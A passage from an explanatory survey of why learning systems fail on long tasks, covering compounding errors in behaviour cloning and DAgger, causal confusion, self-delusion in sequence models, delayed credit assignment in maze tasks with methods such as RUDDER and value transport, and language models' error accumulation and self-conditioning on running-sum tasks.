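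learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + *uT*ε

If the expert could bring the car back within five steps, *u* would be 5 and the bound for the 1,000-step road would be half a step. On the road with the inescapable ditch, *u* is about 1,000 because the expert can't get out either, and the bound is 100 steps again. DAgger therefore helps with mistakes that the expert can still repair. Falls in the racing game were repairable because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track.

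The method also needs an expert who can label thousands of states that the expert did not choose, and a setting where a half-trained policy can safely make mistakes. ε must also be small, because if no policy available to the learner can match the expert in the new states, more labels won't help. The theory overstates the number of rounds needed. It gives a number roughly proportional to *uT*, but 15 rounds were enough for a lap of about 1,000 steps.

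### Whether length itself is to blame

The lost-road calculation is undisputed for a fixed error rate, but it left open whether a learner with a fixed number of recordings must do so much worse on longer tasks. Three later papers give answers that seem to conflict. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the loss must grow with the square of the task's length, whatever the training method. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that ordinary cloning can avoid any dependence on length. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with length.

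The table shows the growth in each setting, leaving out constants and logarithms. *T* is the number of steps, *n* the number of recorded runs, and *S* the number of possible states.

| Setting | Source | Loss compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| A separate rule for every step, a score at every step | Rajaraman and colleagues | *ST*²/*n* |
| The same, but the learner knows how each action changes the state | Rajaraman and colleagues | at most *ST*^1.5/*n* |
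| One rule for all steps, total score between 0 and 1 | Foster and colleagues | 1/*n* |
| One rule for all steps, a score at every step | Foster and colleagues | *T*/*n* |
| The same, but the expert sometimes acts at random | Foster and colleagues | up to *T*/√*n* |
| Continuous actions, smooth learner, unknown dynamics | Simchowitz and colleagues | can be exponential in *T*, relative to the error on the recordings |

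Foster and colleagues get rid of the square by counting whole runs instead of steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, it makes no difference which of them is driving, because both take the same actions, and so visit the same states, until the first disagreement. The expert's recordings can therefore measure ρ directly. If total scores range from 0 to *R*, then:

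expert's score − learner's score ≤ *R*ρ

Foster and colleagues make ρ small by minimizing log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Language models are trained with the same loss. The sum of this loss over a run measures how probable the policy makes the expert's whole sequence of choices. With *n* recordings, minimizing it reduces ρ to the order of log|Π|/*n*, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from.

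This formula also holds for the lost road. With an error rate of 0.0001, the learner makes at least one error in 9.5% of runs, and 9.5% of 1,000 steps is 95, which is above the true loss of 48. The error rate changes with length. If one steering rule serves for the whole road, a recording twice as long contains twice as many examples of that rule. The same number of recordings then gives roughly half the error rate per step, so *T*²ε doubles instead of quadrupling.

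Rajaraman and colleagues' learner doesn't get this benefit. In their setting, the right action in a given state can be different at every step, so training on step 10 doesn't help at step 11. The log of the number of possible policies, log|Π|, is then proportional to *T*, so Foster and colleagues' formula also gives *T*². Querying the expert, as DAgger does, can't help in the worst case. The difficulty comes from states that the learner never reached in training, where it has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads.

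Nearly all current systems share one set of weights across steps, so the more favourable setting seems closer to practice. Foster and colleagues tested it by training on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, scaling scores to the same range for every run length. The clone did not fall further behind the expert as the runs got longer, and in the Atari game the gap narrowed slightly.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, even an interactive method can't beat the *T*/*n* rate. But they assume that the expert's exact policy is among those the learner can choose. The kart controller computed its steering as a weighted sum of pixel colours, which almost certainly can't reproduce a human player exactly. It also chose from a continuous range of steering angles and was trained on squared error. DAgger's clear advantage in the racing game therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

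Simchowitz and colleagues study continuous actions. A clone that is always a hundredth of a degree off disagrees with the expert at every step, so ε and ρ are both 1 and the bounds above allow complete failure from the start. A useful theory has to measure how far apart the two actions are and account for whether the system shrinks or enlarges small deviations. If every step enlarged a deviation by 10%, a tenth of a millimetre would become 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

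Simchowitz and colleagues show that this can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. Their proof constructs two such systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the learner can't determine from the recordings which system it is controlling. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would copy the expert poorly. A smooth policy that copies the expert well will therefore destabilize one of the two.

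In a 2025 simulation of a system built this way, each policy acted on the results of its own earlier actions. The expert keeps one coordinate at exactly zero, so a policy's error was its distance from zero in that coordinate. The error of an ordinary cloned network grew considerably over the run. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise from random numbers in stages, did better. It did better still when it executed four or eight actions at a time without observing the state in between, presumably because this gave the system time to settle before the policy reacted again. Sending no commands, or random ones, produced larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and by the end they were smaller than those of every learned policy.

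The result shows that a clone's corrections can cause the instability, but not how often real robots fail this way, because the system was designed to be hard to imitate. The theorem leaves open several ways to avoid the failure, including policies that plan several actions ahead and expert recordings that cover a wide enough spread of states. Pomerleau's shifted images served much the same purpose as these wider recordings. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable by itself, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

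### The brake light

A learner can also copy the right actions for the wrong reason. Pomerleau's network drove well along a dirt road with a ditch on the right, but swerved from side to side when driving the other way, with the ditch on the left. He inspected its internal units and found that it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch. Tests in the original direction would not have exposed this.

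In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a case in which the misleading cue comes from the driver's own actions. A camera films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can learn to brake only when the light is on, while one trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for pedestrians. Both networks do well on the recordings, but only the second drives well.

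The fault is hard to see in the recordings because the rule "brake if the light is on" is almost always correct there. Suppose the driver brakes five times in 1,000 frames, for 20 frames each time, and the light turns on and off one frame late. The rule is wrong only at the first frame of each braking manoeuvre and the first frame after it, which makes ten errors, or 99% accuracy. When the network drives, however, the light starts off, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses another name for this, the latching problem.

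Scoring each run as a whole, as Foster and colleagues do, would reveal the rule's failure, because the rule disagrees with the driver in every run that includes braking. Testing only the frames where the driver starts to brake would also reveal it. Averaging over all frames makes the failure hard to see because the few decisions that matter are outnumbered by hundreds of easy ones.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simple control tasks and games by adding the previous action to what the learner sees. In the video game Pong, for example, they printed it as a number in the corner of the screen. The network that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings and played worse. They also point to an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game, which compared networks with and without a record of the car's recent positions:

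| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A developer who picked the network with the better validation score would have picked the worse driver, which is strong evidence that validation scores can mislead. De Haan and colleagues call the result strong evidence of causal confusion, their term for mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. The support for that explanation is weaker, because Wang and colleagues did not test whether the network was copying its past actions, and the collision counts varied widely.

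To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contained a policy for every subset. They then ran these policies, recorded the total reward of each run, and used linear regression to estimate which inputs helped. In two of the tasks, driving a car out of a valley and making a one-legged robot hop, this method identified the right inputs after a few dozen runs. The reward was enough to identify the wrong cue because a policy that relies on that cue does badly when it acts.

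Asking the expert to label the states on which the policies disagreed most also worked in those two tasks. To get similar results, DAgger needed hundreds of labels in the valley task and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. In the Atari games, scoring whole runs worked but asking the expert did not. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

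### Taking one's own action as evidence

The network with the brake light could see the pedestrian, but sometimes the learner can't see the expert's reason for acting. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that when the expert and the learner have different sensors, copying the expert no longer guarantees good results. Foster and colleagues' guarantee also no longer holds, because no policy available to the learner can depend on a fact it doesn't observe. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats both problems as hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded fact influences both the expert's action and what the learner sees.

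*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses the case where the fact stays hidden. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A sequence model, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

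Now the model chooses a box by sampling from its own predictions, and it picks box 1. In its training data, every opened box contained the prize, so it predicts with certainty that box 1 does too, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The error comes from treating the model's own action as if the expert had chosen it. Write θ for the hidden fact, *a* for the action and *o* for the observation that follows. An onlooker watching the expert should update the probabilities like this:

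*P*(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(*a* | θ) × *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

The middle factor is there because an expert who knows θ reveals something about it by acting. If the model picked the action without knowing θ, the action reveals nothing, and that factor must go:

*P*(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) × *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

The notation do(*a*) comes from causal inference and marks an action imposed from outside. The model may still learn from the results of its action.

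In the box example, opening the box corrects the mistake immediately, but with noisier feedback the mistake can last. Ortega and colleagues show this with a game of five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and gets nothing. This result is three times as likely if another machine is best, so the odds that machine 3 is best, rather than any particular other machine, should fall to a third. But a model that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other. Overall, the odds double, so the model becomes more confident that machine 3 is best after playing it and losing.

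Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each way of updating. With the wrong update, the model settled on a bad machine in two runs, and in one of them it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. With the right update, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation of the odds explains their results.

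The clerk who recognised the sender of the Northfield email is an expert of this kind. In her traces, she always opens the sender's account. An agent that learned from them could guess an account and then treat its own choice as evidence that the account is correct. This makes a silent failure harder to correct, because the agent has less reason to check after the wrong step than before it.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy resembles DAgger. The learner predicts the expert's action and acts on a sample from its own prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals the right action, and the training loss depends on the probability the learner had assigned to that action. The run then continues from what the learner did. Because the learner's actions carry no information about the hidden fact during training, it learns not to treat them as evidence. DAgger was designed for a different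 problem, and its benefit shrinks once a learner can predict the expert perfectly. When there is a hidden fact, using a larger network or more recordings doesn't remove the bias.

This remedy needs an expert who is present during training. With recordings alone, the rest of a recording no longer applies once the learner's action differs from the recorded one. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may be different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues describe this as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the hidden fact could be.

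The bias matters little when the observations soon reveal the hidden fact, because the two ways of updating then give nearly the same answer. This may be why cloning works well in many tasks. Language models are exposed to the problem because they learn from text whose writers knew things the text doesn't state, and then continue text they have produced themselves. The same mechanism may contribute to self-conditioning, a language model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

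## Maze tasks with an early clue and a late reward

Reinforcement learning requires only a score, with no expert to copy, but if the score comes at the end, the learner has to work out which of its steps earned it. Pignatelli and colleagues trace this problem, called credit assignment, to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

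Researchers often study silent, delayed errors in mazes where only one or two decisions matter. The T-maze is a corridor with a junction at the far end, where the agent turns up or down. One arm holds a reward, and a clue near the start shows which. The cells between the clue and the junction all look the same. The version in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) gives the agent four binary numbers. Two show the clue, but only in the first cell. Of the other two, one is 1 in the corridor and the other is 1 at the junction.

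### Seeing the clue or fetching it

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) introduces two mazes that differ by a single step. In the passive maze, the agent starts in the cell with the clue. In the active maze, the clue is one cell to the left of the start and the junction is far to the right, so the agent must first step away from its goal to see the clue.

A run lasts *T* steps and ends with a reward of 1 if the agent chose the correct arm. The agent also receives a small penalty at each step when it is behind schedule. In the passive maze, the schedule allows no wrong moves in the corridor, so any wrong move there is penalized immediately. In the active maze, the schedule allows exactly one step left to see the clue. An agent that skips the clue and walks right is ahead of schedule and isn't penalized either, so the two first moves lead to the same rewards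 until the final step. At that step, an agent that saw the clue can earn the reward every time, while one that didn't earns it half the time.

Ni and colleagues use this delay to define a credit assignment length. Let *G*ₙ(*a*) be the expected total reward over the next *n* steps if the agent takes action *a* now. The credit assignment length of a decision is:

the smallest *n* for which *G*ₙ(best action) > *G*ₙ(*a*) for every worse action *a*

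For a whole task, the credit assignment length is the longest such *n* that an optimal agent encounters, which is 1 in the passive maze and *T* in the active one. The memory length, which is *T* in both mazes, is the number of recent observations needed to predict the next reward and observation as accurately as the full history would. The passive maze therefore tests only memory, while the active maze also tests whether the agent can learn that its first step mattered.

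When an agent skips the clue, the mistake doesn't affect its rewards until almost the end of the run. The Northfield agent was in a similar position. It could have asked which practice the email came from, but for a month nothing would have shown that the question was worth asking.

### Longer memory, same credit problem

Ni and colleagues trained agents that differed only in the network that read the history, which was either an LSTM or a small transformer. All the agents used the same form of Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action. Each result is an average over ten random seeds.

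| | Passive maze | Active maze |
|---|---|---|
| Memory length | whole run | whole run |
| Credit assignment length | 1 step | whole run |
| LSTM agent | falters from 250 steps | fails at 250 steps |
| Transformer agent | solves every length tried, up to 1,500 steps | fails at 250 steps |

The transformer could remember a clue for 1,500 steps, so forgetting probably doesn't explain its failure at 250. It also scored above zero in the active maze, so it was reaching the junction. Ni and colleagues conclude that the limiting factor was credit assignment. Transformers did better than LSTMs at lengths of around 100. Adding layers helped up to about that length but not beyond it, and four layers did no better than two.

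The two abilities are harder to separate than they appear in the table. In the passive maze, every run begins with the clue, so the agent always gets practice in using it. In the active maze, fetching the clue increases the agent's reward only once it knows how to use the clue, and it can practise using the clue only in runs where it happens to fetch it. Some of the failure at 250 steps may come from this circular dependence.

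The memory result also weakened in a more realistic task with camera-like images. The agent saw a colour, collected apples for a while and then had to choose the square of that colour from a set of three. At long delays, the transformer's success rate stayed close to one in three, the rate expected from guessing. The apples made up most of the total reward, so the agent had little to gain from remembering the colour. All the transformers were small by current standards, and Ni and colleagues did not test whether much larger ones would do better.

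Several later papers extend the work on memory. *Memo* (2025) uses a T-maze of length 2,000, but its agent can only move forward in the corridor, so the final turn is the only choice and the credit assignment length is 1. *Memo* argues that attention helps with credit assignment because a late training signal can directly adjust what the network stored early. This helps the network store the clue, but the agent still has to learn whether fetching a clue is worth a step.

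*Decision Titan* (2026) adds a memory to a transformer that sees only the last five steps, and the memory keeps learning while the agent runs. The transformer solved a small maze in which the clue lay six steps back only with this memory. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), the agent learns which observations to keep, and in the passive maze it soon matched an agent whose window was long enough to include the clue.

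*MATE* (2026) alters the active maze. Its agent sees a false clue at the start and can't move towards the junction on its first step. An agent that ignores the real clue therefore no longer gets a head start, so success in this version would not be directly comparable with success in the original.

### How noise hides an early choice

Credit assignment length counts steps but, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, does not measure how much the rewards in between vary. That variation can matter more than the delay.

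Suppose that an early choice between two actions makes a difference of 1 point to the total. After it come 400 steps, each adding a random reward with variance 1 that has nothing to do with the choice. The learner tries each action in *n* runs and compares the average totals. The variances of independent steps add up, so the total of one run has variance 400, the average of *n* runs has variance 400/*n*, and the difference between the two averages has variance 800/*n*. For the 1-point difference to equal two standard errors:

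1 = 2 × √(800/*n*), so *n* = 3,200

With only 4 noisy steps after the choice, the variance of the difference is 8/*n*, and 32 runs per action are enough. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of noisy steps.

Even in this best case, with 3,200 runs per action, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. A real learner also has to make many such comparisons at once while its behaviour keeps changing.

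*Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) derives a similar rule for methods that adjust a policy directly. When the rewards in the middle of a run vary a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update for an early action is inversely proportional to their variance. The paper tests this in the Key-to-Door task, where the agent can pick up a key, then collects apples, and finally reaches a door that opens only if it has the key. Even a plain LSTM agent learned to take the key when the apple rewards varied little, but it failed to learn this as the variance grew.

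The usual way to reduce this noise is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. At 500 steps, it counts for:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%

An agent trained this way would give up 1 point in 500 steps for a hundredth of a point now.

Discounting limits the noise, which helps an agent learn about rewards that come soon, but it makes distant rewards almost undetectable. If every step adds noise of variance 1, the variance of the discounted total levels off at 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, however long the run is. But the 1-point difference shrinks to 0.0066 points. Detecting it at two standard errors would take 8 × 50/0.0066², or about nine million runs per action, compared with 4,000 without discounting.

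### Learning from the next step's estimate

The calculation above describes Monte Carlo learning, which judges an action by the actual total of the run. Temporal-difference learning avoids most of the noise by judging it from the next step. It keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the total future reward from each state *s* and, after every step, moves that estimate a little closer to the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state:

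*V*(*s*ₜ) ← *V*(*s*ₜ) + α[*r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)]

Here α is the learning rate, for example 0.1. *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) averages over many earlier runs, so noise from later steps does not enter the update directly.

A drawback of temporal-difference learning is that a late reward takes many runs to affect the estimates for early states. Suppose all estimates start at zero, there is no discounting, and the only reward comes at the end. The first run changes only the estimate for the last state, the second run also changes the one before it, and so on. A state 500 steps from the reward gets its first update in the 500th run, and that update is α^500 times the reward, where α is the learning rate. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the first update shrinks exponentially in this way, and conclude that temporal-difference learning needs exponentially many updates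 to correct its estimates.

This seems too pessimistic for a corridor that every run follows from end to end, because later runs add to the first tiny update. After *n* runs, the estimate for that state equals the reward times the probability of getting at least 500 heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. With α = 0.1, the estimate reaches half the reward after about 5,000 runs, so the time needed grows in proportion to the distance. Learning takes longer when runs branch at random, because each run passes through only some of the states.

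Eligibility traces, a common refinement, pass part of each correction directly back to earlier steps, but that part also shrinks with distance. At a factor of 0.9 per step, 0.5% remains after 50 steps.

Hidden states cause a different problem, which more runs don't solve. For example, a Key-to-Door task might not show on the screen whether the agent has the key. Suppose the door gives 1 point with the key and nothing without it, and the agent takes the key in half its runs. The room with the apples looks the same either way, so a learner that goes by the current view gives it a single estimate of 0.5. That estimate is correct on average, but it is the same whether or not the agent took the key, so the learner finds no benefit in taking it. Given enough runs, Monte Carlo learning would find the benefit because it compares the actual totals.

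If the memory still records the key when the agent reaches the apple room, the learner can give the two situations different value estimates. But temporal-difference learning must still pass the value back through all the steps in between. Ni and colleagues' agents learned this way, which helps explain why a better memory was not enough in the long active maze.

### Redistributing the final score

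RUDDER shortens the delay by giving each step its share of the final score as soon as the step happens. It trains an LSTM on completed runs to predict, at every step, what the run's total will be. If *g*ₜ is the prediction after step *t*, then:

new reward for step *t* = *g*ₜ − *g*ₜ₋₁

A correction at the end makes up any difference between these rewards and the true total. Since every run keeps its original total, the best policy stays the same even if the predictions are poor.

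Suppose an agent in the active maze fetches the clue in half its runs and always follows it. Its average score is 0.75, which is also the initial prediction. Stepping left raises the prediction to 1 and stepping right lowers it to 0.5, so the first move immediately earns +0.25 or −0.25. Steps along the corridor earn nothing because they don't change the prediction. Random rewards along the way would change the prediction when they occurred and would no longer add noise to the credit for the first move.

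An agent that doesn't yet follow the clue gains nothing by fetching it, so the prediction would stay at 0.5 until the junction. At that stage of learning, RUDDER would reward only turns that matched the clue. Once the agent had learned to make those turns, the prediction would begin to rise when the agent fetched the clue.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a grid where only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The right pair subtracted 50 points immediately and added 150 at the end, while any other pair added 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right pair in about 1,100 runs, and Q-learning with eligibility traces needed about 187,000. The researchers left Monte Carlo learning out of this comparison because it doesn't pass information back from step to step, though they note that it solves the task very quickly. In another task, Monte Carlo learning needed an average of 10,921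 runs at a delay of 10 steps and 41,922 at a delay of 30, while RUDDER needed 3,520 and 3,667.

On the grid, the average number of runs that Q-learning needed grew roughly with the square of the delay, while RUDDER's learning time hardly changed. That is impressive, but it doesn't support the RUDDER paper's claim that the advantage is exponential in the delay.

Across 52 Atari video games, adding RUDDER to a standard method raised the final score in 29 and lowered it in 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. The gains were large in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues picked out for their delayed rewards. For example, the score rose from 56 to 192 in *Bowling* and from 1,616 to 4,770 in *Seaquest*. But in *Gopher*, it fell from 102,916 to 23,367. The researchers attribute the failures mostly to the LSTM, which in some games learned slowly or rewarded events that made no difference.

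RUDDER in effect turns credit assignment into a prediction problem, in which an LSTM must connect early events with late results. The method needs completed runs with different outcomes, because an LSTM that has seen only failures cannot learn what distinguishes them from successes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also note that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences.

Even a good predictor can give credit to the wrong step. If a symbol on the screen shows that the agent has the key, the LSTM can predict the outcome from the last image alone, and picking up the key gets no credit. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues feed the LSTM the changes between successive observations, so the key appears in the input only when the agent picks it up.

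The recorded run must also contain something that predicts the outcome. In the Northfield case, nothing in the run distinguishes the right pick from the wrong one, so both would earn the same reward. But the method could learn that runs tend to end better when the agent asks the customer first, and reward asking.

Later methods build the step rewards differently. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that spreads the total reward evenly over all the steps, and another that fits step rewards so that they add up to the total. *TRACE* (2026) rewards each of a language-model agent's tool calls by how much it improves a prediction of the correct answer.

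### Sending value back through memory

Hung and colleagues use the agent's own memory to find the step that deserves credit. Their agent stores a compressed record of every step and learns to retrieve the records that help it act and predict its future reward. At the door, for example, it retrieves the moment when it saw the key, because that helps predict whether the door will open. Their algorithm, Temporal Value Transport, treats a strong retrieval as a sign that the earlier moment mattered. If the agent at a late step *t*₃ retrieves the record of an early step *t*₁, the training target for the early step becomes:

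target for *t*₁ = *r*(*t*₁) + γ*V*(*t*₁ + 1) + *cV*(*t*₃)

The last term, which is new, adds a fraction *c*, such as 0.9, of the value predicted at the late step, as if the agent had received it at the early one. This term excludes the steps in between and their noise. In Key-to-Door, the target's variance in the phase with the key was nearly 100 times smaller than the actual total's.

They also compared passive and active versions of a task in which the agent sees a coloured square, collects apples for 30 seconds, and then chooses the matching square from four. In the passive version, the square is in view at the start. An agent with this memory learned the task even with a discount factor of 0.96, under which a reward 30 seconds away has practically no weight. It only had to remember the colour, because the reward followed soon after the final choice.

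In the active version, the agent had to search two rooms for the square before the apples came. With apples worth five points each, the agents without value transport never learned to search, and found the square only by accident. The agent with value transport learned to search reliably, and learned faster than the same agent without value transport did when the apples were worth nothing. It also succeeded when the interval was 60 seconds.

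For value transport to work, the memory must store the early event before the agent can know that it matters. Hung and colleagues train the agent to reconstruct its observations from what it stores. In the passive task, an agent with the same kind of memory but without this training did worse. The agent must also reach the late reward by chance often enough to learn which memories predict it. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first reward requires a long and exact series of moves, value transport never started.

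A retrieval shows that a memory is useful for a prediction or decision, but the action the agent took when it stored the memory may have had nothing to do with the reward. Stray retrievals can therefore reward irrelevant actions in tasks that don't need long-range credit. Hung and colleagues found slightly worse results on one such task, in which memory was useful but rewards came soon after the actions that earned them.

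## Language models keeping a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how reliably language models carry out simple steps in a long task. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets a word, looks up the number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. Unlike a maze agent, the model doesn't have to discover which step matters. It needs no plan, because the words arrive in order, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in its input.

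Suppose "alarm" stands for 88, "coach" for −31 and "doubt" for −64. The correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. If the model reports 67 after the second word and then subtracts 64 correctly, it reports 3, which looks like any other total. Every later total will also be 10 too high if the model makes no further mistakes. Someone who reads the totals without redoing the sum would miss the error, but a short program reading the same text would catch it immediately.

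Sinha and colleagues use two measures to separate the first mistake from its consequences. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest addition is correct given the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. In the example, the third answer counts as wrong for task accuracy and right for turn accuracy.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

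Horizon length is the number of steps a system completes without error at a stated success rate. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes *H* steps without error with probability *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to the success rate *s* gives:

*p*^*H* = *s*

*H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*)

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

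| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is close to 0.693/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would look negligible on a single-step test, but it extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress can appear to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

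### Errors that lead to more errors

The first experiment used seven models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), with 100 runs each. The models had to give each total without writing out any reasoning. All except the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first step, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, still fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. By the formula, a horizon of 15 steps corresponds to a step accuracy of only 95.5%. Within each family, larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones that did equally well on the first step.

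Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they had to do only one operation, either looking up words or adding two given numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look up each number.

Turn accuracy also fell over the course of a run. Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes, the growing length of the text and the model's own mistakes in it. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. This varied the error rate of the history while keeping its length fixed.

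The models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history was entirely correct, which is an effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

Larger models were better at long tasks but no better at coping with earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training, which rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text. A text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. The same ability to follow patterns in a text lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples, and it is stronger in larger models.

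However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's horizon was so short. Horizon length counts the steps before the first mistake, and until then the history contains no mistakes to imitate. Any decline in accuracy before that point must have another cause, such as the length of the text. After the first mistake, self-conditioning makes further wrong totals more likely.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in annotated failures from three tests of agents. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (general research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks) resembled self-conditioning, because the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from altered histories, since an agent may repeat a mistake only because its original cause is still there.

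### What thinking changes

Developers use reinforcement learning to train thinking models to write out a chain of reasoning before each answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The cause may instead be that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Presumably the models added up all the words again from the beginning, which would make the earlier wrong totals harmless. Starting again is possible in this task only because every word is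 still in the input.

Other tests in the same study fit the second explanation but don't establish it. Limiting Gemma3-12B's history to the last few turns let it continue the task for longer. Dropping earlier turns suits a running sum because the next total depends only on the previous total and the new word. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step, with the reasoning kept in the history, did not remove self-conditioning. But those models differed from the Qwen3 thinking models in both their training and the contents of their history, so the result fits either explanation.

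Asking the models to recheck the previous total at every turn helped Gemma3 early on, but the checks filled up the space available for text and accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

A later experiment makes the second explanation harder to accept as a general rule. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. This took 196 tool calls in the right order, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from each call to the next. The success rate fell sharply when the harness, the ordinary code that runs the tool calls and passes back the results, stopped returning the model's earlier reasoning. Moving the same reasoning into the visible replies did not help, and those runs usually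 failed within the first 12 to 24 calls.

Deleting past reasoning therefore does not always protect the model. But Pai and Xian did not plant errors in the history, so their experiment doesn't show whether gpt-oss-120b conditions on its mistakes. A direct test would keep the Qwen3 models' reasoning in the history and vary the share of wrong answers, as before.

When the reasoning was kept, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint on one provider's servers were correct. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, that would mean 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no fingerprint. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the implied accuracy per call to 99.2%, although some of the 71 were development runs that Pai and Xian had stopped.

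Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed beyond six words. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result is equivalent to about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's to one in 1,900. Each model had only 20 to 50 runs, and newer generations have since replaced these mid-2025 models.

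### One wrong value carried forward

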